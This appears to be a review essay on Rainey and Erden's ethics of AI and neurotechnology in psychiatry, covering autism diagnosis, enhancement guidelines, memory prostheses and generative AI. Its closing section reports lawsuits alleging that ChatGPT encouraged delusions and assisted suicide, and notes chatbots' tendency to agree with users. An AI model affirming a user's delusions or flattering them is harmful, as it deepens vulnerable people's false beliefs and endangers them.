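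*Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct recent test of whether models can distinguish what a group requires from what its members happen to do, and its results favour Rainey and Erden. A small language model joined a debate with two other models that followed a hidden, arbitrary rule, such as replacing "because" with the made-up word "brimble". If the newcomer broke the rule, the others withheld their reasoning on a set of hard exam questions. A record of past debates was not enough for the newcomer to learn the rule, even when a leading model was used. It did much better with an added component for working out and applying norms.

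The researchers then gave the established members harmless quirks that nobody enforced. The newcomers copied these too, and those that followed the real rule best also copied the most quirks. Finally, the researchers capped answers at 200 words and added quirks that used up space, such as writing a sonnet before answering. The strongest model lost more than half its performance on both the exam questions and the rule. Preschool children, by contrast, copy fewer pointless actions when copying has a downside for them, according to research that Wynn and colleagues cite.

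This is close to the confusion that Rainey and Erden describe, since the models treated what members happened to do as what the group required. But the rules were deliberately silly, so the experiment shows little about moral or practical reasons. Components designed to attend to the refusals also seemed to copy fewer quirks, which suggests a shortcoming that better design could reduce rather than a limit on all statistical learners.

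### Whether anything matters to the AI

Rainey and Erden also claim that AI has no interests beyond completing its operations, so nothing in the process is better or worse "for the AI itself". No test of performance could settle this, because a language model might give Marta excellent advice about the funeral even if it made no difference to the model whether she went.

Keshet (2026) defends a similar view in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*. He argues that moral responsibility requires an agent that makes commitments and regards its actions as its own. In his account, a language model turns inputs into outputs according to learned probabilities, and any meaning in the outputs is derived rather than the model's own. He holds that the random variation in its answers is not choice, and that moral reasoning in the text doesn't show that reasons guided the model.

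Both arguments move too quickly from how the software works to what it lacks. Rainey and Erden write that AI may seem to look for reasons, but "in fact it operates according to statistical methods". Marta operates by electrical and chemical signals, and she still looks for reasons. Rainey and Erden would agree, since they accept that neural activity underlies every conscious state. They therefore need a further argument that statistical processing, unlike neural processing, cannot amount to caring about anything. They may find one in Korsgaard's practical self, because it is unclear what a language model would be protecting or pursuing when it left the lever alone.

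Psychiatrists can often set this question aside. A program that analyses only brain recordings will miss the reasons of the man with the radio, because his recording doesn't include what he believes about his neighbours. So the fourth step is sound for such programs, even without a theory of norms. A language model with a transcript of his interview might list his reasons quite well. But if nothing matters to the model, it cannot take responsibility for a decision to treat him against his wishes, and a person would still have to.

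### Jotterand and Bosco's commentary

Fabrice Jotterand and Clara Bosco replied to the paper in the same journal with *Keeping the "Human in the Loop" in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2020). They agree with most of it. They accept that statistical methods leave out people's beliefs, desires and motives, that the datafied brain is not the "proper brain", and that technology could reduce patients to neuroscientific norms. They also see a possible benefit in AI that frees doctors to spend more time with patients.

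Jotterand and Bosco would allow AI-enabled neurotechnology in clinical medicine only if it serves human ends, respects personal identity and promotes human interaction. They call these three conditions the imperative of humanity, and derive five further requirements from it: information, transparency, participation, consensus and accountability.

The conditions are easier to accept than to apply. Marta's implant serves a human end because it relieves her depression. Whether it respects her identity depends on the same question about personality that divides writers on DBS. The third condition could even count against an implant that worked so well she rarely needed to see her psychiatrist.

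The commentary also departs from the paper more than its friendly tone suggests. Jotterand and Bosco endorse "normalizing brain functions", quoting earlier work by Jotterand and Giordano, whereas Rainey and Erden warn against steering unusual brains towards the usual pattern. The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because Jotterand and Giordano aim to restore patients, as far as possible, to their own health before the disorder, not to a population average. But that aim gives little guidance for someone whose brain has always been unusual, and Marta might not want to return to being the person she was before her illness.

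Jotterand and Bosco are also more pessimistic about machines. They write that even a very sophisticated robot "will never understand the human condition", while Rainey and Erden say only that it "remains unclear" whether an AI could appraise reasons as people do.

Jotterand and Bosco misreport the paper on one point. They present Rainey and Erden as saying that AI's role as a decision-maker sets human and artificial intelligence "in opposition", but in the sentence they quote from, Rainey and Erden say there is no need to oppose the two. Readers who know the paper only through the commentary could easily take it for an attack on AI.

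### What brain-inspired computing borrows

If AI's trouble were that it is too unlike a brain, engineers could try to make it more like one. Holland High Tech's *Neuromorphic computing* (2025) explains that neuromorphic chips imitate how neurons send signals and how synapses, the connections between neurons, learn by growing stronger or weaker. Such chips often store and process data in the same place, which saves energy, and they do many things at once. At Erden's own university, Wilfred van der Wiel's group is building analogue chips of this kind, according to the University of Twente's *Can the brain help us fix AI's energy problem?*

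Ordinary AI also borrows from brains. Early artificial neural networks used many simple units loosely modelled on neurons, and later ones borrowed their layered structure from the parts of the brain that handle perception. But AI borrows selectively, and some of its best methods may have little basis in biology. Backpropagation, the standard way of training neural networks, adjusts the connections by tracing errors backwards through the network, and brains are unlikely to use it in its exact form.

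These examples come from Farisco, Baldassarre and colleagues (2024), in *A method for the ethical analysis of brain-inspired AI*, a product of the HBP. They asked whether brain-inspired AI raises any ethical issues that other AI does not. To find out, they considered practical issues at four levels: how the AI works, how people use it, how people see it and how it affects society. They also examined more basic questions about its goals and concepts.

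Many of the practical issues were more acute versions of familiar ones. Brain-inspired systems might use less power and become cheap enough for more people to own, or they might be so expensive to develop that a few companies control them. Other issues were more specific, such as the risk that better technical understanding of brains could help criminals interfere with people's mental states. The label "brain-inspired" could also mislead people, who tend to think of the brain as a model of efficiency and may trust a machine that copies only a small part of it.

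Farisco and colleagues found that the newest issues were among the basic questions. Engineers who copy the brain might be following a human-centred prejudice about what intelligence must be like, and might copy human failings too. If they could reproduce the abilities that make people moral agents, people would have to ask whether the machine was one too and whether humans were as special as they had thought. The researchers considered such human-level systems far-fetched at the time, but could not logically rule out that a brain-inspired system might reason morally.

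They also noticed that, because brains differ between individuals, any general principle of "the brain" comes from a statistical analysis or from somebody's selection. A system modelled on adult brains, for example, might leave out what is distinctive about young ones. Rainey and Erden would recognise this difficulty. Arbib (2025), in *Artificial intelligence meets brain theory (again)*, adds the scientific caution that success in fitting artificial networks to brain data should not distract researchers from finding out how brains work.

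Erden does not appear to have written about brain-inspired computing. The University of Twente's list of her publications from 2021 to 2024 includes no titles on the subject, and her 4TU.Ethics profile mentions AI and neurotechnologies but not this field. The 2020 paper is relevant only by implication. If evaluating reasons requires a practical conception of oneself, formed in a social and bodily life, then copying the brain's structure does not by itself provide evaluative norms.

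Rainey and Erden think that every conscious state has a basis in neural activity, so they have no obvious reason to deny that a complete working copy of Marta's brain, with her memories and something like her body and her family, could weigh reasons as she does. Today's neuromorphic chips copy far less than that. If a hospital ran its diagnostic program on one, the program would still learn from the same recordings and the same psychiatrists' labels, and the main difference might be that it used less electricity.

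## Later work on diagnosis, implants and generative AI, 2021 to 2026

In the 2020 paper, conversation between doctor and patient was the main safeguard against a machine's mistakes. Within a year, Erden and Rainey were writing about a diagnosis in which that conversation often goes wrong.

### Autism assessment in adults

In *Automating autism assessment* (2021), Erden, Hummerstone and Rainey considered whether AI could help diagnose autism in adults. Autism is present from birth, and doctors identify it by differences in social communication and by repetitive or restricted behaviour. According to British health service figures in the paper, adults waited an average of 361 days from first contact to diagnosis in 2019, and those aged 45 to 64 waited about 480 days.

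Enthusiasts hoped that AI would shorten the wait for a diagnosis, make up for a lack of specialists and support doctors who were unsure. Most of the proposed programs analyse the results of existing tests, such as the Autism Diagnostic Interview-Revised. In this test, an interviewer asks the person or a carer 93 questions over an hour or two, rates each answer, and adds up scores for social interaction, communication and repetitive behaviour. Anyone who reaches the cut-off in all three areas receives a diagnosis. Other researchers have looked for signs of autism in brain scans, or built robot playmates that adjust to a child while recording the child's behaviour. Erden and colleagues point out that it is hard to tell where diagnosis ends and treatment begins with such a robot.

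Interviews can mislead because many autistic adults have learned to hide their difficulties, which psychologists call masking. If a man of fifty has taught himself to make eye contact and rehearses small talk before every party, an interviewer might see good social skills and rule out autism without learning how much effort they take. The interviewer may also be neurotypical, meaning that their brain works in the way considered usual, and may treat unfamiliar behaviour as a fault. Erden and colleagues cite Damian Milton's "double empathy problem", the idea that autistic people may lack insight into other people's minds, but other people equally lack insight into the minds of autistic people.

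This complicates the 2020 argument, because if the patient's account and the doctor's reading of it can both be wrong in the same direction, there is more reason to want a second opinion from a machine. Erden and colleagues partly accept this. They think software could avoid some of a doctor's biases about gender and culture, and could keep up with new research. It might also miss fewer autistic adults if its designers built in an understanding of masking.

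Erden and colleagues' doubts are mostly about the data. In the 1980s American psychiatrists changed their diagnostic manual, and doctors diagnosed more children with autism as a result. Some of those children are now adults who value being autistic as part of who they are, though they would not receive the same diagnosis under current criteria. Many autistic advocates describe autism as a difference, whereas the official criteria list only deficits. A program trained on old cases would keep applying the old standard, even if every recording in its data was accurate. Most of the machine learning studies in one review they cite also used just two labels, autistic and not autistic, which poorly fit adults who have spent decades adapting.

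Success at a task can also hide a problem. Someone who concentrates for six hours may produce excellent work but feel unable to stop. A program that scores the work will count the concentration as a strength, while a doctor who asks about it might learn that the person finds it distressing.

Erden and colleagues never define what a diagnosis is for, but their examples suggest that a useful assessment gives people a correct label and also helps them understand themselves and get support. Adults who were diagnosed late report that going without a diagnosis had left them short of support and had affected their sense of identity.

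The paper is less convincing about waiting times. Erden and colleagues suggest that removing the face-to-face interview could shorten them, but later observe that most of the tools only supplement a clinician's assessment. If so, the tools might save little time. Erden and colleagues also give no figures for how often such tools are wrong.

Canvas Dx, a device for diagnosing autism in young children, combines a parent's questionnaire, a doctor's questionnaire and ratings of home videos. The FDA authorised it in 2021. *Evaluation of an artificial intelligence-based medical device for diagnosis of autism spectrum disorder* (Megerian and colleagues, 2022) compared its results with specialists' diagnoses of 425 children aged between 18 months and six years. The device gave a definite answer for only about a third of the children. Specialists agreed with about 81% of its positive results and about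 98% of its negative results.

The device can give no answer in unclear cases instead of forcing them into one of two categories, which partly addresses the complaint about two labels. But with this option, most of the families still needed a specialist. The study also treated the specialists' judgement as correct, so it could not reveal a bias that the specialists and the software shared. And small children have had little time to learn masking, so the figures provide almost no evidence about the man who rehearses his small talk.

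The case for better tools remains strong. *Artificial intelligence for tracking social behaviours*, a systematic review, describes continuing concern about how reliably clinicians apply current observation methods. *Latest clinical frontiers related to autism diagnostic strategies* reports that autism still has no established biomarker, so brain-based diagnosis looks no closer. Researchers behind a more recent AI model call such systems "early prototypes" in the University of Plymouth's *AI model offers accurate and explainable insights to support autism assessment*. *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* compares experienced and inexperienced clinicians making decisions with and without AI support. Studying clinicians as well as software is a better way to test Erden and colleagues' worry that a biased doctor will interpret the software's output in a biased way.

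### Rules for enhancement research

Erden's work with Philip Brey, another philosopher at Twente, was more practical. Erden and Brey (2021) wrote *Ethical Guidance for Research with a Potential for Human Enhancement* for scientists seeking money from Horizon Europe, the EU's research funding programme. They define enhancement as a change to the human body, made through science or technology, that aims to improve performance beyond "normal" functioning, whereas therapy aims to restore functioning to typical levels.

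Applicants must first ask whether their project aims at enhancement, and then whether anyone could use its results for enhancement without much further research. One of Erden and Brey's examples is a cochlear implant that, at certain settings, would let its user hear sounds beyond the human range. The second question is more useful because some enhancements begin as unplanned by-products of medical research.

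A team that answers yes to either question should name enhancement as an ethical issue in its proposal. When the project starts, it should make a fuller assessment, then update it as the work goes on and keep a record. Some projects, such as those that would damage healthy tissue without medical need, are ineligible for funding unless the team changes the design.

Several of the rules turn concerns from 2020 into requirements. Rainey and Erden had feared that a closed-loop device would prevent its user from revising their first decision. Erden and Brey want researchers to protect a person's ability "to reflect on and amend their own position". They accept that personalities change, but say this ordinarily happens through people's decisions, relationships and introspection, and that an enhancement should not disrupt that process. They also ask researchers to tell recipients about reversible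 alternatives, and to consider who would own the software in a device that its user could not remove.

Erden and Brey want an enhancement, especially an irreversible one, to offer a clear benefit that is likely to last over the recipient's life, and they want empirical studies of the risks. But they note that clinical trials, as currently defined, cover only therapeutic enhancement. Researchers who want to enhance healthy people would need equivalent studies, and an ethics committee might refuse to approve these because participants would run a risk with no proven medical benefit. The requirement for empirical studies may therefore be impossible to meet for implants in healthy people, and the guidance could work much like a ban on them.

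The definitions are also in tension with *Correcting the Brain?*, in which Rainey and Erden objected to treating the usual pattern as a goal. Erden and Brey nevertheless define therapy as a return to the typical. They put "normal" in quotation marks and warn researchers against stereotypes about average and disabled bodies. But a funding body has to draw a line somewhere, and Erden and Brey do not suggest a different one.

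Erden and Brey then published a version for a wider scientific readership in *Science*, *Ethics guidelines for human enhancement R&D* (2022), which again starts from what is "typical or normal". In the University of Twente's *Technologies to improve human performance raise ethical concerns* (2022), Brey says there had been no systematic way to oversee such research. The article gives the example of amphetamine, which treats attention deficit hyperactivity disorder but can also sharpen a healthy person's concentration. In both cases the drug can cause mood swings and anxiety, which may affect the user's decisions. A patient may have good reason to accept that risk, while a healthy student has less to gain.

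The student might also feel unable to refuse if everyone else in the class took the drug. Erden and Brey advise against developing any internal or irreversible enhancement for workplaces, schools or armies, because people there may come under pressure to accept it.

In *An ethical assessment of powered exoskeletons*, Erden and Rainey (2024) trace that pressure from the clinic to industry and the military. A powered exoskeleton is a motorised frame that a person wears to move or lift. It costs around €80,000 and may let someone with paraplegia walk again, but Erden and Rainey worry that it could also encourage people to see disability as a problem to correct and to neglect ramps and lifts. A low-paid warehouse worker could hardly refuse to wear one that the employer had bought. Managers might then expect longer shifts, and an exoskeleton that learned the job from its wearer could eventually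 replace the worker. Soldiers, who may carry 60 or 70 kilograms on deployment, have even less freedom to refuse, and an enemy who hacked the software might control their movements. Erden and Rainey admit that the enhanced "super soldier" is still far-fetched. Their concern about low-paid workers is less speculative, since employers already require protective equipment.

### The memory prosthesis

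A hippocampal cognitive prosthesis, which is implanted in the brain, raises the same questions. The hippocampus, deep in the brain, helps to form new memories and is one of the first parts to lose cells in Alzheimer's disease. *Prostheses for the will*, written before the device had been tried in people, describes the original hope that a microchip would stand in for the damaged circuit. The chip would restore the circuit's inputs and outputs, so that someone who could no longer form memories might do so again.

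The first human trial, reported in *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall* (Hampson and colleagues, 2018), was more modest. It involved epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains to locate their seizures. The patients looked at a picture and, after a short delay, had to pick it out from several others. The researchers used each patient's recordings to build a model that predicted how cells in one part of the hippocampus should fire in response to activity in another. They then stimulated the cells in the predicted pattern while the patient looked at new pictures. Performance improved by 37% on the task and by 35% on a later recognition test.

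The stimulation pattern came from the patient's own brain, so the trial avoided one danger that Rainey and Erden had described, which was correcting a person towards a population average. But it did not involve people with Alzheimer's disease, whose hippocampus may be too damaged to supply such a pattern. It also tested memory for pictures over short periods, which is very different from remembering a conversation with one's daughter last week.

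Erden and Brey used the device as a test case for their guidelines in a 2023 paper, *Neurotechnology and ethics guidelines for human enhancement*. It suits this purpose because an implant that restored memory in people with dementia might also improve memory in healthy people. A later review of memory prostheses, *Integrating neural decoding, memristive materials, and adaptive control frameworks*, credits Erden and Brey with six principles for cognitive enhancement: well-being, informed consent, justice, autonomy, social responsibility, and one concerning enhancement as a job requirement. The review adds that regulators have routes for approving therapeutic devices but lack frameworks for enhancement, a gap the guidelines were meant to fill.

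Correspondents then tried to widen the debate in a letter titled *Ethical considerations of cognitive enhancement technologies*. Erden and Brey published a two-page response in the journal *Artificial Organs* in December 2024, according to the University of Twente.

In *Memory, identity, and technology*, Van der Weij and Erden (2025) argue that the device's developers rely on functionalism, the view that a mental state depends on what a system does, whatever the system is made of. If functionalism is right, a chip that does the same job as a piece of hippocampus can replace that tissue without changing anything in the person's mind. Van der Weij and Erden call such accounts too uncertain to adopt uncritically. They argue that differences between the chip and the tissue could change what it is like to have a memory, and so affect the person's identity, autonomy and authenticity.

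Erden already knew of this concern. In 2012 she co-edited a conference volume that included *I remember me*, which disputes the idea that a neural implant threatens identity no more than a pacemaker does.

A retired teacher with early Alzheimer's disease who receives the implant might look at a photograph of her grandson's wedding and correctly say that she was there and that it rained. She would pass a recognition test, but she might know these facts as if she had read them, with no sense of having been there. If she felt this way about most of her recent life, she might reasonably say that the device had given her information rather than memories. Nobody knows whether it would feel like this, and researchers could learn a lot by asking the people who try it.

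A functionalist could reply that if the implant leaves out the feeling of having been there, it doesn't do everything the hippocampus did, so the engineers have copied too little. If so, the argument undermines the engineers' confidence more than it undermines functionalism. That may be enough for van der Weij and Erden, since they end with proposals for researchers, and an engineer can test for missing functions without settling what minds are. The teacher might also prefer memories without the feeling of having been there to no memories at all.

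### Generative AI

In July 2026 Erden turned to generative AI in *Bubbles, crises, and harms*, a paper for a symposium she helped organise at the University of Sussex. In the abstract, which appears in AISB's *Hype, Promise, and Speculation*, she is much more hostile to the technology than in anything she wrote with Rainey in 2020. She finds "multiple failures in definition, form, content, and application", but still wants people to use these systems well, aware of their limits.

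Erden begins with the replication crisis, in which researchers, at first mainly in psychology, repeated published experiments and often failed to get the same results. She thinks generative AI's methods and training data deserve similar suspicion, partly because outsiders often cannot see them or work out where a failure occurred.

Another paper at the symposium, by Adrian Gavornik, Katarína Marcinčinová and Marek Havrila, shows how this can happen in computer science. They traced five connected publications on recommender systems, the software that suggests films or products. Later researchers had reused earlier code, including its errors, and their results agreed because they shared those mistakes. This is good evidence about research practice in one part of the field, but weaker evidence about generative AI itself, because a customer can test whether a model is useful for a given job even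 if the papers about it are poor.

Erden also cites reports of fabrication. That criticism still holds for some leading models, which in late 2026 often produced guesses when they lacked the answer. These guesses can be hard to spot because they may sound as confident as correct answers.

Her evidence about AI reasoning is out of date. She quotes a 2025 finding of "accuracy collapse beyond certain complexities", but in 2026 AI systems produced long, computer-checked proofs, some of the most impressive of them after her talk. Models still make mistakes in reasoning, but a general collapse on hard problems is no longer a reason to doubt them.

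Erden finally asks whether generative AI meets the criteria for being an "artificial intelligence". Generative AI does meet the very broad definition that she and Rainey used in 2020, but she may now have a stricter standard in mind, such as understanding or acting for reasons. She and her fellow organisers point out that calling a product "AI" raises expectations and attracts money. But settling the question would not help a hospital decide whether to use the product, because a program could help or harm patients whether or not it deserved the name.

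Erden sees considerable scope for harm in several areas, including mental health care. In 2025 several families sued OpenAI, alleging among other things that ChatGPT had encouraged delusions and had assisted or failed to discourage suicide. These allegations concern a product for the general public, and do not show how a supervised tool would perform in a clinic or how many people chatbots have helped.

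They do point to a danger that Rainey and Erden missed in 2020, when the two feared that machines would replace conversation with measurement. A chatbot offers conversation at any hour, and the symposium's organisers note that it tends to agree with its user. If the man who believes that his neighbours are listening through the wall told a good psychiatrist, the psychiatrist would take his reasons seriously without confirming them. A chatbot that agreed with him might give him new reasons to believe it.
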